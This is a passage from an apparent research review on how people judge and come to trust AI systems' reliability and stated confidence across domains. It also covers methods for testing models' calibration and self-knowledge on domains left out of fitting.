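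These reactions make sense if a single quantity, ability, determines success on every problem. Suppose an able solver gets 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, a weak solver gets 80% and 20%, and both types are equally common. Solving a hard problem raises the probability that the solver is able from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%, while solving an easy one raises it only to 54%. Failing a hard problem lowers it to 33%, and failing an easy one lowers it to 20%. The calculation is correct, but the figures of 95% and 60% were wrong for ChatGPT because they came from human performance.

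Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that a similar idea of ability explains why, for most pairs of questions, seeing how a system does on one doesn't change people's beliefs about how it will do on the other. People think of mathematics and physics as related abilities, so they use what they learn about a system's performance in one to predict its performance in the other. They don't make this inference between mathematics and literature, which they see as unrelated.

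### All-or-nothing adoption

Someone who assumes that a single ability determines success on every task has trouble dividing tasks between AI and people. Dreyfuss and Raux model a manager who assigns easy and hard problems to either people or an AI system. She knows how well people do but learns about the system only from the problems she gives it. If the system beats people on hard problems, she concludes that its ability is higher and gives it the easy ones too. If it does worse than people on easy problems, she concludes that its ability is lower and stops using it. Dividing the problems is never stable for a manager who judges difficulty for AI entirely by difficulty for people, even when it is the best choice. Using no AI is always stable because she then sees no evidence that could change her mind.

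In the experiment that tested this, people solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, and the AI system solved 66% of both. The best plan was therefore to use AI only for the hard problems. With ten of each kind, that would average 14.4 right answers, compared with 13.2 from using AI for everything and 10.1 from using only people. Participants first made 60 practice decisions, one problem at a time, and saw whether the solver they picked succeeded. They then chose who should solve the final twenty.

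The researchers presented the system to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and text that appeared as if someone were typing it. They described the same system to the other 58 as a black box, without any reference to a person. In the Morgan group, 34% used AI for everything and 55% chose the best plan, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group.

More than half of the Morgan group chose the split that the theory rules out, so the theory describes only some people. Another result supports the proposed mechanism. After the practice decisions, participants who thought Morgan was good at hard problems also tended to think it was good at easy ones, whereas the two beliefs were unrelated in the black-box group.

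The size of the effect is uncertain. The regression estimate of the difference in over-adoption is 19 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 35. In an earlier sample of 309 people, over-adoption was also lower with the black box, but participants did not make the best choice more often. Many of them had misjudged which problems people find hard, so Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" and ran the experiment again. Only this smaller, later sample therefore provides evidence that the black box improves decisions. The black box also lowered participants' initial expectations, but the effect on over-adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for this. A presentation that makes people more cautious could lead to worse decisions when it is best to use AI for everything.

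### Mistakes that no person would make

People also judge an error by how human it looks. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting and sometimes misreads them. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat and advice on brands of baby food are equally useless, but the baby food advice seems much stranger because a person is less likely to misunderstand the question that way.

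The researchers found pairs of real conversations in which Dewey had failed on the same question. Parents had rated both answers equally useless but one more reasonable. The researchers showed the reasonable errors to 451 current or expecting parents and the unreasonable ones to 454 others. Belief in Dewey's performance fell 80% more after unreasonable errors. When participants could choose a link to Dewey or to articles, 49% of those who had seen reasonable errors chose Dewey, compared with 39% of the others. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey afterwards.

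Dreyfuss and Raux regard parents' stronger reaction to strange errors as a mistake because Dewey is accurate overall. But two equally useless answers may not be equally informative, since a system that confuses car seats with baby food might also make more errors elsewhere. The experiment did not test whether strange errors predict further ones, though it does show that parents reacted to more than how useful the answers were.

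### Consultants and GPT-4

Experienced professionals can also misjudge where AI will help, even in their own field. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group were given realistic assignments. The study became widely known as a working paper that year, and the journal version appeared in March 2026. The title refers to the uneven boundary of what AI can do. Tasks on either side of it may look equally difficult to a person.

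About half of the consultants developed a new shoe in 18 steps, from listing ideas to writing a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 did such work well. The others recommended which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this case so that the spreadsheet looked complete but crucial details were in the interview notes. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given all the material. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write good prompts.

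| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality of work, 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe project: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence of argument, 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on the shoe project and sped it up by about a quarter, but on the brand case it lowered the share of correct recommendations by 19 percentage points, averaged over the two AI groups. Consultants who also received the overview did worst, although the difference between them and those with GPT-4 alone was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

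The coherence scores help explain why such errors are hard to notice. Graders who didn't know the right recommendation found the arguments of consultants with GPT-4 clearer and more persuasive, even when the recommendation was wrong. A reader who treats a well-constructed argument as a sign of careful analysis, as she might with a colleague's memo, would be misled.

No consultant did both tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that success on one caused overreliance on the other. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also didn't ask the consultants how well they expected GPT-4 to do. They chose the brand case because GPT-4 failed at it, so the 19-point gap shows how much using GPT-4 can hurt performance on such a task, but not how common such tasks are.

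### Why an average can understate the errors users meet

In Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uneven reliability is like a bridge that rests on pylons. The pylons are tasks for which the model knows the answer, and the planks between them are its guesses. Long planks sag more than short ones. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average length of the span under her feet is

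0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A person who can tolerate an average span of up to 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the engineer's figure but should refuse it based on the walker's.

The full model replaces the bridge with a line of tasks. The correct answer changes randomly from one task to the next, so knowledge of one answer is less informative about tasks further away. The AI model knows the answers at randomly scattered points and interpolates between them. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, its expected squared error is

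error = d × (X − d) / X

This error is zero at a known point, largest in the middle of the gap, and X/6 on average across a gap of length X. If there are λ known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap of average length 2/λ. The average error a user encounters is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) for a gap of average length.

Adding knowledge, like adding pylons to the bridge, makes every part safer but leaves the spans just as uneven. With twice as many pylons, the spans are 1 and 4 metres long, and 80% of the walker's distance is still on the long ones. Gans uses this to explain why models can improve steadily on benchmarks and still surprise their users with failures.

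A user who would exactly break even by relying on every answer would do better if she knew the expected error for each task and skipped the tasks where it was too high. Gans's formulas imply that she would gain about a third of the value of a perfect answer per task. Knowing the expected error for each task requires more than calibration, since a calibrated model may give every answer the same confidence.

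### How far the bridge model applies

The gap between 5 and 6.8 metres arises because the engineer averages over spans, whereas benchmarks average over questions. If a benchmark's questions came from the same places as the user's, four fifths of them would also fall on long spans, and its average would match the walker's figure. The model therefore supports a narrower claim, which Gans also makes, that benchmarks are misleading when too many of their questions come from areas that the training data covers well. The model contains no data, so it can't show whether this happens.

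Users don't necessarily spread their questions evenly. Many ask about common things, which are also common in the training data. Someone who spends 80% of her time on the short spans averages only 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 metres under her feet, so the engineer's figure of 5 metres is too pessimistic for her. The same may be true of the pharmacist's questions about common drugs, but not of her question about an unusual contract.

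Unevenness persists as the system scales in this model because new knowledge is added at random. A developer who looked for failures and trained on those tasks would put new pylons in the middle of the long spans. One pylon there would make the spans 2, 4 and 4 metres long and bring the average and the walker's figure much closer together (3.3 and 3.6 metres). The model also excludes general rules, since the answers between known points vary at random. A system that has learned how to add can work out sums it has never seen, however far they are from its training examples.

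### Why learning where a system works is slow

A user who can't see where a system is reliable has to learn it from experience. Gans models this as estimating reliability across tasks from answers the user has checked, and derives a limit on how fast the largest remaining uncertainty can shrink. Learning is slow even for a sophisticated user when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks.

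Testing a model on every kind of task can take too long to be useful. If tasks differ in five features, such as subject, length and rarity, and each feature has four levels, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 kinds of task. A developer who checks 20 answers a day would need 512 days to check ten of each kind, and would probably have replaced the model by then. If each level of a feature raised or lowered reliability by a fixed amount, regardless of the other features, she would have only 16 numbers to estimate, and a few hundred checked answers might be enough.

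To predict where else a system will succeed, users need some assumption about which tasks are alike. Human difficulty is a convenient basis because people already know roughly what others find hard, and it lets them rank all tasks on a single scale. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, however, ChatGPT's errors didn't follow that scale. A user who stops giving the system a certain kind of task also stops learning how well it does that task, so an unjustified low opinion can last indefinitely.

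### What still holds for newer models

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 are obsolete, and so are the findings about what they could do. Leading models now rarely fail at school mathematics, and the brand case would need a new pretest to show which side of the boundary it is now on. The findings about people depend less on the model, because participants formed their expectations from the questions and a few results. Vafa and colleagues didn't name a model when they asked participants for their beliefs. How people form these expectations may still change as they gain experience with AI.

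*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a later test, run with GPT-4o in January 2025, of how well people predict a model's choices rather than whether its answers are correct. Three hundred people made nine economic decisions, such as how much of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, and then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf. On average, people gave 27 tokens and predicted that the chatbot would give 32, but GPT-4o gave 49. In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to people's own choices than to GPT-4o's.

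Participants also projected their own preferences onto the chatbot. For the eight decisions with a numerical answer, if one person's own choice was 10 units higher than another's, their prediction of the chatbot's choice was 3.5 to 4.9 units higher. Participants' choices also predicted what they expected in a giving task they hadn't done themselves, which suggests they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. When 300 other people predicted human choices instead, the link with their own choices was about as strong. People with more experience of AI weren't clearly less biased in this way, and their predictions were no better.

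He and colleagues expect people to keep projecting their own preferences onto models released after GPT-4o, because people with different preferences make different predictions about the same model, and they can't all be right. The gap between the average prediction and the model's choice, however, could disappear if new models behaved more as people expect.

Better models could also reverse the harm from judging a model's accuracy by how hard a problem is for people. In 2023, people expected ChatGPT to be about 90% accurate on easy problems and 65% on hard ones, but its actual accuracy was about 80% on both. If people had the same expectations of a model that solved 99% of both, they would underestimate it on both, especially the hard ones. The main risk would then be using it too little on the problems where it could help most. Overreliance would remain a risk on tasks that people find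 easy but the model still gets wrong.

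## What happens when people rely on confidence that no longer fits

The pharmacist has learned to trust the assistant when it reports 90% confidence about drug interactions, and she sees the same 90% next to its answer about a contract. If only 60% of its contract-law answers at that confidence are right, she will act on four wrong answers in ten while expecting one. Researchers have tested most steps in this sequence, but separately and usually within a single task.

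| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| She learns what the percentages mean on drug questions | Tested within one task |
| She reads them the same way on contract questions | Inferred |
| The percentages no longer match accuracy | Measured for models |
| She accepts confident wrong answers and rejects hesitant right ones | Tested within one task |
| If she discovers the errors, she also loses trust on drug questions | Tested between two types of question |
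| If she doesn't discover them, she keeps making the same mistake | Inferred |

### Learning to read a system's confidence

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested the first step with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots for a second, then saw an AI system's guess at the most common colour, along with its confidence in that guess. They judged whether the guess was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours were equally common, so confidence was the only useful clue. The system was right half the time. Its confidence was well centred for one group, too high for another and too low for a third. A fourth group saw reversed confidence, where high confidence usually meant a wrong answer.

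Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, the share of correct judgments rose from 55% to 87% with the overconfident system and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one, about the same as the 86% reached with well-centred confidence. In the group that saw reversed confidence, the share reached only 69%, and 44% of participants never learned the pattern.

Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with a formula:

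log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

This has the same form as Platt scaling, so people were in effect fitting a recalibration map in their heads. Such a map can fail in a new domain, just as a developer's can. In the overconfident group, b fell to −1.9 and w rose to about 2.8. With these values, a person who sees 60% confidence (log-odds of 0.41) puts the chance that the answer is right at only about 32%. That suits the overconfident system, whose 60% answers were nearly always wrong. But the well-centred system's 60% answers were right about 96% of the time, so the same person would reject good answers if she switched to it. Li and Steyvers didn't switch anyone between systems, and they name transfer as an open question.

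Biswas and colleagues found that people carry over beliefs about a system's overall accuracy, so they probably also carry over their reading of its percentages. This may be worse when the subject is unfamiliar. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people adopted the AI system's answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 36% of the time when they were most sure. The pharmacist is probably less sure of herself in contract law, so she may rely on the assistant more there, even though she knows less about its accuracy in that subject.

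### Confident wrong answers and hesitant right ones

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied what happens when a system's confidence misleads people (*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, AAAI 2026). They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI system, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on half the puzzles. Its confidence label fitted on eight puzzles (high when the advice was right or low when it was wrong), misled on seven, and was medium on the other five.

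| | Confidence fitted | Confidence misled |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Appropriate reliance is the share of cases in which people used the advice well, for example by correcting their own error or resisting a wrong suggestion. Automation bias applies when people started with the right answer and received wrong advice. It is the ratio of cases in which they ended up wrong to cases in which they stayed right. Conservatism bias applies when people started with a wrong answer and received right advice. It is the ratio of cases in which they stayed wrong to cases in which they corrected themselves. For either ratio, a value of 1 means the two outcomes were equally common.

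Low confidence in right answers therefore distorted people's choices more than high confidence in wrong ones. Most people who needed the right advice ignored it when it came with low confidence, while people who already had the right answer kept it more often than not, even when wrong advice came with high confidence. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) likewise reports that people gained less accuracy from an underconfident system's advice because they disregarded it. Lowering all of a model's confidence percentages therefore isn't enough to make it safe in a new domain.

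Fregosi and colleagues call the two columns "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but every participant used the same system, and even a perfectly calibrated system gives some wrong answers with high confidence. The experiment shows how such answers affect people, and such answers are more common in domains where confidence matches accuracy poorly. If people reacted to each answer as they did here, their average gain would be 15.5 points when a quarter of the answers misled them and 6.5 points when three quarters did. The columns also contain different puzzles, in a fixed order, so the puzzles may explain part of the difference.

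On a four-point scale, participants rated advice with fitting confidence only slightly more useful than advice with misleading confidence (2.21 against 2.09). The level of confidence affected ratings much more (2.48 for high confidence against 1.87 for low).

A system's confidence can also affect how sure people are of themselves. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI system showed high certainty (about 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 when it showed low certainty), whichever type of explanation they saw. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which this effect persisted after the system was gone, and feedback only partly reduced it. The pharmacist might therefore also overestimate her own ability to spot a bad answer about a contract.

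### After a few confident errors

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested what happens when confidence that people have learned to believe suddenly misleads them. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated system's answer and confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the result. One group saw ten ordinary answers, then five wrong ones with 70–100% confidence, then 45 ordinary ones. After the five errors, this group bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw no such errors.

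Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Winnings from question 19 on | Average bet, last 20 questions | Right judgments, last 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 188¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 193¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 158¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 147¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 118¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five errors, people eventually judged the answers almost as well as the group without errors, but they still bet about a fifth less. This caution cost them money. They won or lost exactly what they bet, so anyone who thought their judgment was more likely right than wrong would have earned the most on average by betting the full 10 cents.

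The design probably made the five errors unusually surprising. Among the ordinary answers, right ones had 45–85% confidence and wrong ones 20–55%, so every answer above 55% was right. The five errors were the first exceptions to this pattern. Someone used to a calibrated system expects one in ten of its 90% answers to be wrong, so they might react less strongly.

Five correct answers given with low confidence reduced participants' later earnings slightly less than five confident errors did. Participants earned 4.2 cents per question after the low-confidence correct answers, 4.0 after the confident errors, and 5.2 when they had seen neither.

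In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and put the confident errors in only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other, even though the system's confidence there was as good as before. This experiment comes closest to the pharmacist's situation, but it shows how distrust spreads rather than trust. It suggests that if she discovers a few confident errors about contracts, she may start double-checking sound answers about drugs.

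All of this depends on feedback, which participants received after every question. If the pharmacist ends a contract because of bad advice, she may learn of the error months later from the supplier's lawyer, or never, and until she does, she has no reason to change how she interprets the percentages.

### When there is no percentage to read

Many assistants show only text, so people have to infer confidence from the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025) measured how well people do this. The 301 participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now obsolete, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities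 and didn't show to participants.

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates of whether the models were right reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. People's estimates also had a much higher expected calibration error than the models' confidence, a difference known as the calibration gap. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. However, the researchers had picked questions to cover low and high model confidence about equally, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to better performance would look overconfident on these questions.

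Longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers but no better at judging which were right. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Across all three models, people's confidence rose with length, but their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and phrase. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments followed the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

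People did respond to the phrases. To simulate a model whose phrases match its confidence, the researchers kept only the estimates for which the two happened to match ("not sure" for low confidence, "somewhat sure" for medium and "sure" for high), and both gaps narrowed. Matching phrases to confidence would work less well in a domain where a model is overconfident, because the model would attach "I am sure" to more wrong answers and make them more persuasive. Although the questions covered many topics, the study didn't test whether experience with one topic changed people's estimates on another.

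### Warning people about errors

A warning is the easiest remedy to apply. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested it in three experiments with a simulated diagnosis task. Participants classified tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells, first 60 with recommendations from an AI system and then 25 without. The system was wrong on every sample with one mix of colours and right on all the others. Some participants had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, or that 80% were correct. Others had read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives participants' error rates on the samples the system got wrong.

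| Experiment and message | With the AI system | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no message | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: no AI system at any point | 4% | 6% |

The general warning nearly halved these errors in the second experiment, but in the third it had no significant effect while the system was giving advice. After the system was switched off, the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never used it, while the unwarned group still did. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so even this benefit is uncertain. The benefit of stating the error rate instead of the accuracy, which Vicente and Matute recommend, is also uncertain,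 because the groups given those two figures in the first experiment didn't differ significantly.

Participants classified the other samples equally well with or without a warning. This was to be expected, because people working alone made few errors on this task, so rejecting good advice did no harm. On a contract question that the pharmacist can't answer herself, general suspicion of the advice could lead her to discard right answers too. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) adds that the effect of a fixed disclaimer may fade with long use.

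Vicente and Matute tested only one task, but their system had a weak spot that users had to find. Participants in the third experiment who had noticed errors estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Both groups still followed the bad advice on about a third of the affected samples, so knowing how often a system fails evidently doesn't tell people where it fails.

### Responding to a user's level of trust

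An assistant could also change its behaviour when a user trusts it too much or too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust*, using school science questions with members of the public and diagnoses with doctors. For each of 30 questions, users answered alone, then saw a simulated assistant's answer and confidence and could change their own answer. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors who had first disagreed with the assistant accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% otherwise. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

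When trust was below 5, the assistant added an explanation supporting its answer, which reduced wrongly rejected advice by 13–31%. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced wrongly accepted advice by 10–23%. Both kinds of explanation worked less well when the assistant always showed them, and constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate. With a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, adapting the explanations to trust raised the accuracy of final decisions from 58% to 68% at moments of low or high trust.

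The main drawback is the delay, since users who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. A plain 10-second pause also reduced overreliance when trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce underreliance. The method also requires a measure of the user's trust, and asking after every answer would be tiresome. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of answers instead, but their best estimate correlated with reported trust at only 0.51.

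The method worked in two domains, but with different people in each, so nobody brought trust from one to the other. It might still help when someone changes subject. If the pharmacist's trust were still at 9 when she turned to contracts, the assistant would give her reasons for doubt when she needed them. But it would also do this on drug questions, where her trust is justified, because the method responds to her trust rather than to the assistant's accuracy.

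### Telling people where a system fails

A per-task reliability display addresses the problem more directly by telling users how well a system does on each kind of question. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), researchers gave people descriptions of groups of cases where an AI system systematically failed. People's accuracy rose significantly for product reviews and photos of birds but not for satellite images. Part of the gain came from people overriding the system's failures, though this effect was inconsistent. The rest came from people relying on the system more in cases the descriptions didn't cover, where it was more accurate.

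*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) evaluates lessons on when to rely on an AI system, given to people before they began work. The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4% on one task but had no effect on MMLU's exam questions. Showing people recommendations during the work, without the lessons, lowered accuracy by 5% and added six seconds per item. Telling people where a system fails may therefore not help until they have practiced using that information.

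Both studies covered several domains, but they described a system's weak spots within the task at hand. They didn't test whether a display stops people from carrying trust from a domain where the system is reliable to one where it isn't. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as a related open question whether measured reliability figures would give users better-calibrated trust than an agent's own statements of confidence.

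For the pharmacist, such a display might read "drug interactions: 180 of 200 answers at 90% were right; contracts: not tested". The second half would warn her about the subject on which she has no evidence of her own, and it would take almost no work to produce.

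## How to test self-knowledge across domains

A developer can replace "contracts: not tested" on the display with a result by testing in advance whether the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones in domains where nobody has trained or corrected its confidence. This ability is called cross-domain self-knowledge, and the data for testing it are easy to get. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, calibration metrics require only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong judgment for each answer, and most benchmarks already provide both. It is harder to design the test so that only self-knowledge can produce a good score.

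### Leaving one domain out

The basic design has five steps.

1. Choose domains that differ in subject, difficulty, answer format and kind of task, including some pairs that differ in only one of these.
2. Set one domain aside. Fit the recalibration map, probe or confidence training on all the others, and choose the prompt and other settings on them too.
3. Measure ECE, Brier score and AUROC on the domain left out.
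4. Repeat with each of the other domains in turn.
5. Fit on each single domain as well, test on every other, and publish the full source-by-target table with its worst cell.

The matched pairs in the first step show why a transfer fails. Two subjects, two levels of difficulty, two formats and two kinds of task give 16 sets of questions, with eight pairs that differ only in subject. The eight domains in Afrin and Shihab's audit differ in several ways at once, so the audit can show that a correction fails, but not which difference is responsible.

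The third step needs to measure both calibration and discrimination, because one can stay good in a new domain while the other gets worse. When Ni and colleagues moved from mathematics to factual questions, agreement among sampled answers still ranked answers well but became badly overconfident.

*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) uses leave-one-domain-out testing for a different task, converting written survey answers into points on a rating scale. The researchers fitted a temperature on seven domains and tested it on the eighth. They got the same temperature in seven of the eight rounds, and 62% of the ratings in the left-out domains matched exactly. The rate was 50% for the ten answers about satisfaction and 88% for the eight about agreement. With so few answers, chance could explain much of the difference. Readers can judge this only because the table lists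 each domain separately.

Yeh and colleagues corrected the confidence that readers perceive in a model's wording. Their source-by-target table gives the reduction in calibration error, averaged over several models.

| Fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.045 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading questions) | 0.039 | 0.137 | 0.129 |
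| TruthfulQA | 0.073 | 0.149 | 0.146 |

The six transfers reduced the error by 0.083 on average, but the benefit depended on the pair of datasets. Corrections carried over almost fully between SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, while those fitted on MMLU reduced the error on the other two sets by less than half as much as corrections fitted on those sets themselves. The largest shortfall of the six was from MMLU to TruthfulQA (0.045 instead of 0.146), although the smallest reduction was from SQuAD 2.0 to MMLU. A table should also give the remaining error, since that is what users experience.

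Eight domains produce 56 transfers, and the worst of 56 noisy figures will look bad partly by chance. A developer should therefore retest the worst transfer on new questions. More questions can't make up for having few domains. If the eight left-out domains are a random sample of the domains people will ask about, a method that fails in 31% of all such domains would still pass all eight about one time in twenty (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Afrin and Shihab likewise warn that their 448 main transfers come from only eight judges and eight domains, so the count overstates the evidence.

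Cross-domain tests can also narrow a claim. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* claims transfer only within a domain because its predictors gave no consistent improvement in calibration when trained on one domain and tested on another. Its cross-domain figures are averages over all models and pairs of domains, so calibration may have improved for some pairs.

### Why pooled scores mislead

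A developer with answers from many domains might calculate a single AUROC for all of them. Suppose a model is 90% confident in every answer in an easy domain, where 90% of its answers are right, and 30% confident in every answer in a hard domain, where 30% are right. With 100 answers from each domain, there are 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, which form 9,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

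| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Number of pairs | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy domain | Hard domain | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | Right answer |
| Hard domain | Easy domain | 30 × 10 = 300 | Wrong answer |
| Easy domain | Easy domain | 90 × 10 = 900 | Neither |
| Hard domain | Hard domain | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | Neither |

Ties count half, so the pooled AUROC is (6,300 + ½ × 3,000) / 9,600 ≈ 0.81. Within each domain, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. The model's confidence shows which domain is harder, but not which answers within a domain are wrong. ECE doesn't reveal this problem either, because it is zero in both domains. If the pharmacist asks only about contracts, the within-domain AUROC applies to her.

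Pooling can also hide good self-knowledge. Suppose a model gives right answers 50% confidence and wrong ones 40% in the easy domain, but 90% and 80% in the hard domain. It separates right from wrong perfectly within each domain, but the pooled AUROC is 0.34, worse than chance, because most wrong answers come from the hard domain, where confidence is higher.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (October 2026) separated these effects for an AI agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The agent attempted each of 128 household chores several times in a text simulation and stated at every step how likely the attempt was to succeed. About 20% of its attempts succeeded.

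The pooled AUROC over the first three steps was 0.69. It was 0.83 when Hathidara compared whole chores by their average confidence, and the agent succeeded 56% of the time on the quarter of chores with the highest confidence. AUROC was only 0.61 for successful versus failed attempts at the same chore, and this figure is uncertain (95% interval 0.52 to 0.70) because only 20 chores had both successes and failures. The agent's confidence was therefore a much better guide to which chores it could do than to which attempts at a chore would succeed. The same calculation works with domains in place of chores.

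Pooled results also partly reflect how far an attempt has progressed. Failed attempts tend to last longer, so a rule that gives each later step a lower score had an AUROC of 0.82 over all steps, compared with 0.74 for the agent's own confidence. Over the first three steps, the rule did no better than chance.

Hathidara then trained the agent with rewards that compared its stated confidence with the final outcome. ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, largely because average confidence fell towards the low success rate. None of the four versions measurably improved the agent's ability to tell successful from failed attempts at the same chore, but its confidence reflected difficulty earlier. At the first step, before any feedback, the pooled AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Hathidara repeated the experiment in a second simulated environment and describes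 this as transfer, but the repeat involved new training, so it doesn't show whether confidence learned in one environment works in another.

### Asking before, asking after and letting the model decline

If a model states its confidence before attempting a question, a user can send the hard questions elsewhere without paying for an answer. A model that states its confidence afterwards can also use what it found while answering, but whether this improves the estimate depends on the task.

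In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 programming jobs that required substantial changes to existing software. For each job, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. This agent could read the files but not run the code.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
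| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC halfway through | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| AUROC afterwards | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC afterwards, when told to look for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

In all three models, estimates made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary estimates made afterwards, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking solution makes the agent more confident and leads it to give less weight to how hard the task was.

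Telling the agent to look for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30, but its confidence fell about equally for good and bad solutions. Platt scaling produced the same kind of shift and brought the ECE down to 0.01. The other two models' confidence fell more for failed solutions, which would make it better at separating good solutions from bad ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

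Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Last Step Matters*. They had five open models search the web to answer difficult research questions and state their confidence at each step. Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. None of the signals they tested exceeded 0.60 halfway through an attempt or reached 0.70 at 90% of the way. The models often abandoned one line of search for another, so their early confidence applied to a search they later dropped. Retrying when a finished attempt had low confidence worked better than interrupting an attempt midway.

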